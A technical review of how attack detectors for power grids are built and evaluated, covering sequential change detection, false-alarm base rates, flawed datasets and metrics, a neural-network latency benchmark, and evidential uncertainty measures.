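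Better evidence can reduce both delay and false alarms. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares tests for slowly growing false data in a simulated 118-bus grid, each set to a target false-alarm rate of 5%. A test that also used the normal patterns of load variation across the grid detected more slow attacks than one that relied on changes over time. It also raised fewer false alarms, one (1.1%) compared with six (6.7%), though there were only 90 normal recordings. The better test still missed about half of the attacks that grew by 0.02 degrees per step.

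### Using a classifier's scores

Most trained detectors do not calculate likelihoods, but a classifier's probability can sometimes replace them. If *q* is the probability of an attack given by the classifier and *π* is the share of attacks in its training data, then

ℓ = ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) − ln(*π* ÷ (1 − *π*))

If half the training examples were attacks, the second term is zero. An output of 0.9 then adds 2.2 to the running total, so seven such outputs in a row pass the threshold of 13.4. This calculation is valid only if the network's probabilities are accurate. A network that outputs 0.99 when 0.9 would be right adds 4.6 each time and raises an alarm after three readings, so false alarms will be more frequent than the threshold implies.

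Anomaly detectors output distances or errors, which need a different adjustment. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes a CUSUM rule for the residuals of state estimation. The rule subtracts a fixed bias from each score before adding it to the total:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + score − bias)

The bias has to lie between the average score in normal operation and the average during an attack. Suppose the score is the sum of eight squared residuals, each divided by its normal variance. The score then averages 8 in normal operation, so with a bias of 9 the total tends to fall by 1 per step. If an attack raises the average score to 10, the total tends to rise by 1 per step. If an attack raises the average only to 8.8, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm sounds only by chance.

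These substitutes also lose the guarantee of the shortest delay. Du and colleagues found that CUSUM applied to the prediction errors of a Kalman filter was slower than their own method, and they attribute this to the difficulty of estimating measurement noise. They acknowledge that the filter could do better if engineers knew the noise exactly. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* gives a way to calculate how much an approximate ratio lengthens the delay. The detection rate may also be lower. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), a CUSUM test designed for speed detected a smaller share of attacks than a rival method, and according to the paper, CUSUM may do still worse when noise is not normally distributed.

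### Overlapping windows

Classifiers often judge a window of readings and then move the window forward by one reading. With a window of 50, neighbouring windows share 49 readings, so their scores are far from independent. If each score correctly measures the evidence in its window, adding up successive scores counts every reading 50 times. A total of 13.4 then represents only 0.27 units of evidence, so a little noise can cause a false alarm.

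Windows that do not overlap avoid this double counting, but the detector then has to wait for each window to fill. Engineers can instead keep the overlap and set the threshold by running the whole detector on long recordings of normal operation. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once a month, they would need about three months of recordings in which the detector raises no alarms.

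Overlap also makes a per-decision false alarm rate hard to interpret. In Du and colleagues' detector, each reading affects 300 successive estimates, so one odd reading can cause a run of false alarms. A rate of 1% might mean many separate interruptions for operators or a few long ones.

### Putting a price on delay

Instead of fixing the false alarm rate, a utility can state how bad a false alarm is compared with delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives this Bayesian form of the problem, which minimises

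average delay + *λ* × probability of an alarm before the attack

where *λ* is the price of a false alarm in units of delay. The form also assumes a probability *ρ* that the attack begins at any given reading. The best rule, named after the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, updates the probability that an attack has already begun and raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold.

According to *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011), the delay of this rule for a high threshold *a* (on a logarithmic scale) is roughly

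*a* ÷ (*D* + |ln(1 − *ρ*)|)

The extra term represents how much the prior probability of an attack helps detection, and it is negligible for a grid. If a utility expects one attack a year and takes a reading every four seconds, *ρ* is about 1 in 7.9 million.

The rarity of attacks instead lengthens the wait, because the evidence must first overcome odds of 7.9 million to one against an attack, which requires ln(7.9 million), or 15.9. How much more evidence is needed depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with delay. If *α* is the probability that the alarm comes before the attack, the part of the expected loss that depends on the threshold is roughly *λα* + ln(1/*α*)/*D*, which is smallest when *α* = 1/(*λD*). Suppose the utility considers a false alarm as bad as 30 minutes of delay, or 450 readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, *α* is then 1/225 and ln(1/*α*) is 5.4. The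 total evidence needed is 21.3, which takes 43 readings, or 170 seconds. If a false alarm were only as bad as three minutes of delay, the wait would be 152 seconds.

A tenfold change in price therefore moves the alarm by only 18 seconds, so the utility does not need to know the price precisely. The assumption that every second of delay costs the same is more questionable, because when the frequency reaches a relay's limit after 61 seconds, alarms at 152 and 170 seconds are both too late to be useful.

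Early classification of time series involves the same trade-off. A classifier receives a recording gradually and must determine when it has enough data to assign a label, with penalties for a wrong label and for each moment of waiting. The recording has a known start, whereas a change detector monitors an endless stream in which a change may occur at any time or not at all. A control room can use the two methods in sequence, with CUSUM detecting a change and an early classifier then labelling it as a fault or an attack.

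A simple rule is to keep waiting while the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the added delay. Suppose a wrong label is as bad as 60 seconds of delay. If one more second is expected to raise the chance of a correct label from 80% to 90%, the gain is worth 6 seconds of delay, so the classifier should wait. If the next second is expected to raise it only from 90% to 91%, the gain is worth 0.6 seconds, so the classifier should give its label now. Confidence alone does not show how much another second would help, but a measure of missing evidence, such as vacuity, might.

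### Eight neural networks against the clock

A benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026), tests how quickly neural networks can tell faults from attacks. It uses a simulation of a small grid with a solar inverter, a battery and two devices that digitise current and voltage, together supplying 14 signals at 4,800 samples a second. The networks learned to recognise normal operation, 11 kinds of short circuit and six attacks, which altered the scaling of current or voltage readings or falsified the GPS time.

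Each network examined a window of 50 samples, about 10 milliseconds, that moved forward one sample at a time. The raw output jumped rapidly between classes, which would have caused false alarms, so the team averaged the probabilities over 80 samples, or one cycle of the 60-hertz supply. If the highest average probability was below 0.6, the network abstained, meaning it gave no label. The team treats repeated abstentions as a sign of an unknown event. When they simulated a short circuit outside the part of the grid used for training, the network's confidence fell and it abstained instead of choosing a wrong label.

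The main test repeated one stream 100 times, with three short circuits and two attacks that each lasted 0.2 seconds. Classification time runs from the start of an event to the first sample with the correct label. The last column is the sum of classification time, inference latency and 8.3 milliseconds for a delay that the reported times omit.

| Network | Correct labels | Samples with a label | Classification time (ms) | Inference latency (ms) | Combined delay (ms) |
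|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.6% | 97.6% | 3.4 | 57.2 | 69 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 90.9% | 92.5% | 4.2 | 61.7 | 74 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 93.4% | 89.4% | 12.6 | 58.3 | 79 |
| Transformer | 96.9% | 97.2% | 6.3 | 67.8 | 82 |
| Residual network | 95.0% | 96.1% | 5.3 | 72.4 | 86 |
| Convolutional network | 95.7% | 96.7% | 8.5 | 70.2 | 87 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 92.6% | 97.3% | 14.8 | 69.6 | 93 |
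| Graph network | 96.4% | 96.6% | 4.3 | 88.9 | 101 |

The omitted 8.3 milliseconds come from the averaging. The average is centred, so each sample's label depends on the 40 samples before it and the 40 after it, and a live detector has to wait for the later ones. Five of the eight networks have classification times shorter than this wait, which is possible only because the metric assigns each label to the middle of the averaging window rather than to when the label becomes available.

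This effect would occur even with a perfect network. Suppose the network's output switched from certainly normal to certainly attacked at the first attacked sample. The average would pass 0.6 when 60% of the averaged cycle fell after the start of the attack, so the reported classification time would be 1.7 milliseconds. But the last sample needed for that label would arrive 10 milliseconds after the attack started. Averaging only past samples would have shown the true delay.

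Computing time is a larger obstacle. A new sample arrives every 0.2 milliseconds, so about 275 arrive while the fastest network processes one window. Unless the computer processes many windows at once, it will fall behind or have to skip most of them, leaving fewer than 80 predictions per cycle to average. The team ran the tests on a cloud service with one processor core and a graphics card, and suggests that dedicated hardware could be faster. It concludes that the networks are too slow for protective relays, which often have to act within one or two cycles, but could support control and monitoring.

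The average times also don't show the delay in the hardest case, an attack that rescaled the current readings. The perceptron and the Transformer labelled it correctly in under 10 milliseconds, but the two networks with LSTM layers took over 50 milliseconds. If the LSTM's average of 12.6 milliseconds covers all five events equally, the LSTM averaged less than 3.3 milliseconds on the other four. Its accuracy figure is also puzzling because it exceeds the share of samples the network labelled, even though an abstention cannot count as correct.

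Classification time ends at the first correct label, even if the network's output changes a moment later. CUSUM raises an alarm only after sustained evidence, and engineers can choose its threshold to set the average time between false alarms. The 0.6 threshold is not tied to a false alarm rate. Running the same few seconds of data 100 times cannot establish that rate, because the repeats add no new normal operation.

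## Why accurate classifiers still raise too many false alarms

A false alarm rate that looks tiny in a test can still overwhelm control room staff with false alerts, because nearly all the data a detector examines are normal. Suppose a utility's network produces a million traffic records a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile records and 0.1% of normal ones. Staff would then receive about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

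### The base-rate problem

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on three numbers:

precision = *πd* ÷ (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of records that are hostile, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate per record. In the example, precision is 1%. For half the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall to about *πd*, which is one in 100,000.

People tend to overlook *π*, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small office network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. His formula gives these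 precisions:

| False alarm rate per record | Precision if the detector finds every hostile record | Precision if it finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 93% |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves precision, while finding more attacks barely improves it. Staff also learn very little from the absence of an alarm, because on this network "no alarm" would be correct 99.998% of the time even without a detector.

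A power grid would normally face far fewer than two intrusions a day. If a utility faces one attack a year, a detector with one false alarm a month raises twelve false alarms for each attack, so its precision is at best 8%. A hundred substations with one such detector each would together produce more than three false alarms a day.

Grouping related records into one alert reduces the work but does not eliminate false alarms. If the 1,000 false alerts in the first example come in groups of 20, staff have 50 false incidents a day to check instead of 1,000 false alerts. But the ten hostile records may also belong to a single incident, and then only one incident in 51 is real.

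### Test data with too many attacks

Precision is usually far higher in laboratory tests than in operation because the test data contain so many more attacks. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed intrusion detectors for industry. The two public datasets that these papers used most come from a miniature gas pipeline, where attacks make up 22% of the data, and from a water-treatment testbed called SWaT, where they make up 12%. A detector that finds 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal records has a precision of 96% if 22% of records are attacks, as in the pipeline data, but 0.1% if only ten in a million are.

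Accuracy is even less informative. On SWaT, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 88% of the time.

The attacks are also artificial. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) classified 83 datasets covered by earlier surveys and found that 13 came from systems in real operation. Four of those 13 come from industrial or building systems, and the paper's table lists no attacks in them. The other nine record other kinds of internet-connected devices. None of the 83 therefore appears to contain an attack on a working industrial plant or grid. Only seven of the 83 follow an intrusion from the office network into the control system, the route that gives defenders most of their warning.

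Data from normal operation are also scarce. The SWaT recording lasted eleven days, and only the first seven were free of attacks. Developers normally train on those seven days, so they count false alarms in the gaps between the 36 attacks in the last four. If false alarms occur at random, a detector that raises none in four days could still have a true rate as high as one every 32 hours (at 95% confidence). A test this short cannot show that a detector raises few enough false alarms for a control room, however high its score.

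### Near-copies in the training data

Developers often split their data at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. This works if the records are independent, but neighbouring records from a control system are nearly identical. In the earlier example of overlapping 50-reading windows, each window shares 49 readings with each of its two neighbours. There is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of a test window's neighbours is in the training data, so a model can score well by memorising that data.

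*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a random split tests whether a model can separate the classes, but not whether it will "work next month". To test that, developers have to train the model on earlier data and test it on later data. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how much a random split inflates scores. It splits 3.6 million network traffic records once at random and once by recording session, which keeps each session entirely in either the training or the test set, and compares the scores.

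*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists among its limitations that its random split can divide adjacent observations between the training and test sets. A chronological split can also leak information if developers use the test period to choose the alarm threshold. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that this gives the detector knowledge it would not have before deployment.

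Random splits also mean that nearly every kind of attack in the test data has appeared in training. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) removed one kind of attack at a time from the training data of several published detectors and tested whether the detectors could still find it. Published detection rates for such systems exceed 99%, but for some of the removed attacks the rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. This strongly suggests that these classifiers had learned to recognize particular attacks, not what normal operation looks like in general.

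### Equal scores, different delays

Most scores depend on how many records a detector classifies correctly, not on their order. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and two detectors each give one verdict a minute. If both correctly flag five of those minutes and wrongly flag two minutes on a day without an attack, they get the same scores, even if they flag different minutes.

| Detector | Minutes of the attack flagged | F1 | First alarm |
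|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 59% | After 1 minute |
| B | 6 to 10 | 59% | After 6 minutes |

In the earlier example, false readings lead automatic generation control to withdraw power, and relays disconnect customers after ten minutes. Detector A would leave operators nine minutes to respond, and detector B would leave four. If operators need five minutes on average, with the same spread of response times as before, the risk of a blackout is 17% with A and 45% with B.

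A common convention makes this worse by counting every record in an attack as detected once the detector has flagged any one of them. Both detectors then score 91%. Operators do need only one alarm per attack, which is the argument for the convention, but it also rewards detectors that flag records at random. For example, if attacks last 500 seconds each and make up 12% of the test data, a detector that ignores the data and flags 1% of all seconds at random has an F1 of about 2% when scored record by record. Under the convention its F1 is 96%, because it flags at least one second of almost every attack. On a day without attacks, it would falsely flag about 864 seconds.

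Record-by-record scoring has the opposite fault of giving long attacks too much weight. One attack accounts for 63% of the attack records in SWaT. Lamberts and colleagues ran a neural network called Seq2SeqNN that missed this attack but caught most of the others, and its recall was far below that of competing methods.

### Metrics that count time

The simplest remedy is to count attacks and alarms, not records. Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, define an alarm as one continuous warning and recommend three figures:

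- the number of attacks during which an alarm starts
- the number of alarms that start in normal operation, including maintenance
- the average time from the start of an attack to the first alarm

An alarm that begins before an attack counts as false, even if it is still active when the attack starts. Alarms that begin while the grid is recovering count neither for nor against the detector.

These figures are close to what an operator would want to know, but each can mislead on its own. A detector that raises one alarm and never switches it off has only one false alarm. The average delay covers only detected attacks, so a detector that misses all the difficult ones can look fast. A better summary might combine the share of all attacks found within a deadline, such as two minutes, with the number of false alarms a day and the share of normal time spent under alarm.

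The start of an attack can also be uncertain. Kampourakis and colleagues' *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* describes labels that begin after a physical quantity has started to drift. An alarm raised after the drift starts but before the label begins is useful to operators, yet it is scored as false.

Other researchers have tried to combine timing and accuracy in a single number. One family of scores, eTaPR, adapts precision and recall to continuous alarms and gives more credit for early detection. Another, affiliation, was supposed to resist random alarms. But when Lamberts and colleagues tested it on SWaT, a detector that decided by coin toss had a better affiliation F1 than two published detectors. They also found that a detector that scored best on many of the metrics raised so many short false alarms that it looked the least usable on a timeline. They recommend reporting several metrics and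 plotting the alarms, which seems right, since a plot would have exposed most of the faults described here.

### What reviews of the field found

Of the 609 papers in Lamberts and colleagues' review, which covers work published up to 2021, only 48 reported detection delay and 16 used the newer time-aware scores. Metrics that ignore time made up 89.8% of all metrics used. At least a fifth of the papers that gave a detection rate included no figure that depended on normal data, so readers could not tell how many false alarms the detector raised. A further 157 papers used no numerical metric.

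The papers used an average of 1.3 datasets each, and 509 of them used only one. Each compared its detector with an average of 0.5 others, although shared datasets and metrics would have allowed at least six comparisons. Claims to outperform existing methods are therefore often based on little evidence.

The review covers all industries and is five years behind the research, but its main finding still seems to hold. None of the four 2026 studies of false data injection discussed earlier measured the time from the first false reading to the alarm. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* examined 18 surveys and comparisons of datasets published between 2019 and 2026 and found that none reported tests on a continuous stream of data. Seven of them properly covered how researchers split data between training and testing. These counts describe what the surveys covered, so they are weaker evidence about the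 detectors themselves.

*Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a good score on one dataset predicts a good score on another. It compares SWaT with WADI, a water-distribution dataset, and HAI, which includes power generation, by measuring drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching in windows of 60 readings. Compared with normal operation, attacks in HAI showed stronger drift and spikes, attacks in SWaT showed more oscillation and less repetition, and attacks in WADI differed only slightly. A detector tuned to spikes could therefore do well on HAI and badly on SWaT.

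The team also trained a random forest on each dataset, first to separate attacks from normal operation and then to identify the dominant pattern as well.

| Dataset | F1, attack or normal | F1, naming the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85% | 38% |
| WADI | 85% | 43% |
| HAI | 77% | 58% |

The fall in scores is less serious than it looks, because naming a pattern is a harder task and the team generated the labels from its own formulas, not from records of what the attackers did. According to the paper, the lower scores do not prove that ordinary tests hide missed attacks. They do suggest that a detector can recognise an attack without identifying the type of disturbance, which operators need to know because a slow drift and an abrupt valve movement call for different responses.

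### Two power-grid datasets

Power grids have fewer good public datasets than water systems. The best-known comes from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and 5.6% of the papers in Lamberts and colleagues' review used it. It combines measurements from four PMUs with relay logs and alerts from Snort, a signature-based IDS, all recorded on a laboratory testbed. *Machine Learning to detect cyber-attacks* (Tuyizere and Ihabwikuzo, 2023) counts 73,037 records in 15 files. Each record is labelled as no event, a natural event or an attack.

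The dataset is well suited to testing whether a classifier can distinguish a fault from an attack, because it pairs electrical and network evidence. It covers only the disruptive final stage of an attack, so it cannot be used to test detection in the quiet months beforehand. Its labels apply to single records, so a score for classifying those records doesn't measure detection delay.

Tuyizere and Ihabwikuzo's result shows how easily an accuracy score can mislead. They used 2% of the records, about 1,460, and their best model, a random forest, reached 90.56% accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data in turn. They had first balanced the classes by adding synthetic records similar to existing ones. If they added them before dividing the data, as their description implies, the training set contained near-copies of test records. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity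 in Enterprise Environments* calls this the most common defect in detection research. Even if the score is correct, the model mislabeled nearly one record in ten.

Wagner and colleagues created the Sherlock dataset to test detectors over time. It contains traffic from three simulated distribution grids, each with 32 to 72 remote terminal units (RTUs). The simulation covers both the communication network and the power flows, and the RTUs report voltages, currents and power every ten seconds. The three test recordings last 12 hours each and contain a total of 74 attacks, including blocked communication, unauthorised commands and false measurements. They also contain 28 ordinary events, such as maintenance. The third grid has no training data, so researchers can test whether a detector trained on one grid works on another.

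| | Mississippi State and Oak Ridge | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Laboratory testbed | Simulation |
| Can test | Telling faults from attacks | Delay, false alarms during maintenance, transfer to another grid |
| Cannot test | Early stages of an intrusion, false alarms over months | Early stages of an intrusion, protective relays, changes in frequency, false alarms over months |

Wagner and colleagues tried five published detectors on the smallest grid. At first, two gave a continuous alarm for most of the test, and the other three were mediocre. Ordinary switching caused much of the problem, because opening one line changes the flows on others for hours, and no training period contains every valid arrangement of the grid. The team then removed the measurements that switching and maintenance had changed most and reran the test.

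| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms | False alarms caused by ordinary events | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE (limits learned from normal data) | 16 of 18 | 33 | 33 | 81 seconds |
| GeCo (model of the whole process) | 15 of 18 | 94 | 30 | 76 seconds |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 7 of 18 | 10 | 0 | 150 seconds |
| PASAD (drift from normal behaviour) | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 | None |
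| Invariant (rules that always hold) | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 | None |

(The dataset's description lists 17 attacks for this grid, not 18.) The number of false alarms can be misleading without context. PASAD and Invariant, in the last two rows, have the fewest, presumably because their single alarm hardly ever stopped.

GeCo's 94 false alarms work out to nearly eight an hour. The simulation packs a week of changing demand into each 12-hour recording, so a real grid might produce only about 13 a day. Either rate would be a heavy burden, and the team had already removed the most troublesome measurements, a step they say is not feasible in practice. SIMPLE's result is more hopeful because all its false alarms came from ordinary events. With access to the maintenance schedule, it might have avoided many of them without detecting attacks more slowly.

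### What overload does to the response

Staff who receive too many false alerts may stop believing any of them. Axelsson, in the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he used research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. From this, he judged that most operators would already have lost faith in the system if half of all alarms were false. At a precision of 2%, he expected nobody to care when the alarm went off. Dismissing alerts would not be irrational if 98% of them were false. The evidence on operators' trust is indirect, and the threshold of one half is Axelsson's judgement rather than a measured value.

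*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when false alarms are common, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

Even patient staff can receive more alerts than they have time to check. If each alert takes ten minutes, the 1,010 daily alerts in the first example take 168 hours. One analyst on an eight-hour shift can check 48. If the analyst picks them at random, each true alert has about a 5% chance of being checked, and the chance of checking at least one of the ten true alerts is about 39%.

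False alarms also delay the response to real attacks, even while analysts are still checking every alert. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one analyst checks them in order, taking ten minutes on average, with checking times following the exponential distribution used earlier for response times. The average time from an alert to a verdict is then 1 ÷ (6 − *λ*) hours, where *λ* is the average number of alerts an hour.

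| Alerts an hour | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 2 hours |

If six or more alerts arrive each hour, the backlog grows without limit. In the earlier CUSUM example, accepting 30 times as many false alarms made the alarm sound 27 seconds sooner. But for an analyst who is already busy, two more alerts an hour can add 40 minutes to the wait, so a more sensitive detector can make the whole response slower. Real analysts would probably sort alerts by urgency or check them less carefully as the queue grew. Either would shorten the wait, but hasty checks would miss more attacks.

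### Attackers who know the detector

Tests on recorded attacks also leave out attackers who adapt to the detector. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which attackers who know something about a model alter its input to make it give the wrong answer, or corrupt the data it learns from. This is harder on power grids than with images, because altered readings must also obey the laws of physics and get past the utility's other checks. Still, a detection rate measured on recorded attacks probably overstates how often the detector would catch an intruder who has studied it, and utilities should expect the rate to fall once the method becomes widely known.

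Intruders can also exploit how staff respond to alarms. Axelsson recalls an old rule that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. The intruder at the large Polish plant also worked mostly during office hours.

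## Measuring missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A classifier that puts the chance of an attack at 50% may have almost no evidence, or it may have plenty of conflicting evidence. In a substation, the first case could mean that a network sensor has stopped reporting, and the second that network traffic looks normal but the electrical readings do not. An operator would check different things in each case, but the alert shows the same probability. Two other measures can distinguish the cases, vacuity, which is high when a model has little evidence for any answer, and dissonance, which is high when it has strong evidence for incompatible answers.

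### Counting evidence

Suppose a detector has seen *a* attacks and *n* normal cases that look like the current one. Before it saw any, every attack probability *p* between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, each attack multiplies the plausibility of *p* by *p*, and each normal case multiplies it by 1 − *p*. The result is proportional to

*p*ᵃ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With no cases, this curve is flat. With 20 of each kind, it peaks at 50%, and about 95% of the area under it lies between 35% and 65%. Those cases are fairly good evidence that the odds are even.

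The Dirichlet distribution extends this curve to any number of classes *K*. If *e*ₖ is the evidence for class *k* and *α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1, its density is

*f*(*p*₁, …, *p*_K) = Π *p*ₖ^(*α*ₖ − 1) ÷ *B*(*α*), where *B*(*α*) = Π Γ(*α*ₖ) ÷ Γ(*S*)

Here *S* is the sum of the *α*ₖ, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average probability of class *k* is *α*ₖ ÷ *S*.

Subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain opinions that Jøsang developed, splits the same counts into belief in each class and a remainder. Zhao (2022), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, gives the formulas:

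- belief in class *k*: *b*ₖ = *e*ₖ ÷ *S*
- vacuity: *u* = *K* ÷ *S*

The beliefs and the vacuity always add up to 1. Dissonance compares the beliefs with one another:

dissonance = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ × (Σⱼ *b*ⱼ × Bal(*b*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ)) ÷ (Σⱼ *b*ⱼ), with *j* running over every class except *i*

Bal(*b*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ) = 1 − |*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ| ÷ (*b*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

The balance term is 1 if two beliefs are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. With two classes, the whole formula reduces to twice the smaller belief.

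| Evidence for normal, attack | Probability of attack | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20, 20 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0, 8 | 90% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8, 80 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In the second row, *S* is 4, each belief is 1 ÷ 4, vacuity is 2 ÷ 4 and dissonance is 2 × 0.25. The last two rows show that a probability of 90% is ambiguous in the same way.

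Waiting for more readings reduces vacuity but does not necessarily reduce dissonance. If every reading adds one unit of evidence, vacuity after *n* readings is 2 ÷ (*n* + 2), so it falls to 0.1 after 18 readings. But if half the readings support each answer, dissonance rises towards 1, and more readings of the same kind will not show which answer is right. Zhao used vacuity to time early detection of events in sound and video recordings, and found a trade-off between delay and accuracy. Allowing predictions at higher uncertainty led to more overconfident predictions.

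Dissonance does not identify which classes conflict. In a detector with the classes normal, fault and attack, evidence of 0, 12 and 12 indicates that something is wrong but not what caused it, while evidence of 8, 8 and 8 leaves open whether anything is wrong. Both cases have a vacuity of 0.11 and a dissonance of 0.89, so an alert that reports dissonance should also name the classes with the most evidence.

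### Training a network to output evidence

A neural network has no list of similar past cases to count, so it has to learn to output evidence directly. Sensoy and colleagues proposed a way to train it to do this in 2018, called evidential deep learning. Ordinary classifiers end in a softmax function, which forces the outputs to be probabilities that add up to 1 and so cannot show that evidence is missing. An evidential network instead ends in a function that only prevents negative outputs, and the formulas above turn these outputs into probabilities and vacuity.

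Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, restate the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For one record it is

Σ (*y*ₖ − *p̂*ₖ)² + Σ *p̂*ₖ(1 − *p̂*ₖ) ÷ (*S* + 1) + *λ* × KL(Dir(*α̃*) ‖ Dir(1))

The first term measures the error between *p̂*ₖ, the average probability of class *k*, and *y*ₖ, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. The third penalizes evidence that the label does not support. It resets the true class's entry in the network's *α* to 1 and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting distribution is from a flat one. Developers raise the weight *λ* gradually during training so that the penalty does not stop the network from learning.

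With two classes and an amount *e* of evidence for the wrong one, the penalty works out as ln(1 + *e*) − *e* ÷ (1 + *e*). For a record labelled "attack", the loss is then:

| Evidence for normal, attack | Error and variance | Penalty | Total with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4, 4 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.35 |
| 8, 0 | 1.64 | 1.31 | 2.94 |

Without the penalty, a network that cannot tell the two classes apart gets a lower loss by outputting four units of evidence for each class (0.55) than by outputting none (0.67). The penalty makes outputting no evidence the lower-loss option.

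### What the loss really rewards

The penalty has an awkward side effect. Suppose some attacks produce exactly the same readings as normal operation, and half of the training records with those readings are attacks. This is a clear case of conflicting evidence. If the network outputs *e* for each class, its average loss on these records is

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (2*e* + 3) + *λ* × (ln(1 + *e*) − *e* ÷ (1 + *e*))

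With *λ* = 1, the loss is lowest at *e* = 0.12, which gives a vacuity of 0.89 and a dissonance of 0.11, so the output indicates missing evidence. If the developer instead sets *λ* to 0.01 and keeps the data the same, the loss is lowest at *e* = 24, which gives a vacuity of 0.04 and a dissonance of 0.96, so the output indicates conflicting evidence.

The number of records does not appear in the formula either. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum gives the same output for ten such records as for ten million, whereas true counts would give a vacuity of 0.17 for ten and almost zero for ten million. This is a serious problem for an alert meant to tell operators how much evidence there is.

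*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reaches the same conclusion more generally. For ordinary probabilities, some losses are lowest on average when a network outputs the true probability. If 30% of records of some kind are attacks, for example, squared error is lowest on average when the network outputs 30%. No loss seems to do the same for a distribution over probabilities, because training compares that distribution with a single label and never with the true probability. The paper concludes that learning such a distribution requires a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and that the prior then influences the amount of uncertainty reported.

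*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) defines a reference distribution, roughly the spread of predictions that would result from collecting the training data repeatedly. It argues that a method should estimate this spread to measure lack of knowledge in the frequentist sense. Its theory and experiments both indicate that evidential methods do not estimate this spread.

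An evidential network can also be confident about data unlike anything in its training set, since the loss is computed only on training records. Tang and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and tested them on images of other tissues and organs. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give 50%. The standard evidential network averaged 29.9%, so it usually gave the unfamiliar image the lower uncertainty. The failure depends heavily on the data, because the same method averaged 82% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs.

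### Attempts to repair it

Tang and colleagues blame the way the standard penalty spares the true class. Nothing stops the network from inflating the evidence for that class, and it can do so by making its internal signals larger, which then turns any strong signal into "evidence". Their remedy has two parts. They derive a new loss from variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian calculations, and its penalty applies to the evidence for every class. They also compute evidence from the direction of the internal signal instead of its size:

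*e*ₖ = softplus(*γ* × (cos(*x̂*, *r*ₖ) − *m*))

Here *x̂* is the internal signal, *r*ₖ is a learned prototype of class *k*, *γ* and *m* are learned constants, and softplus is a smooth function that is never negative. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the evidence has an upper limit.

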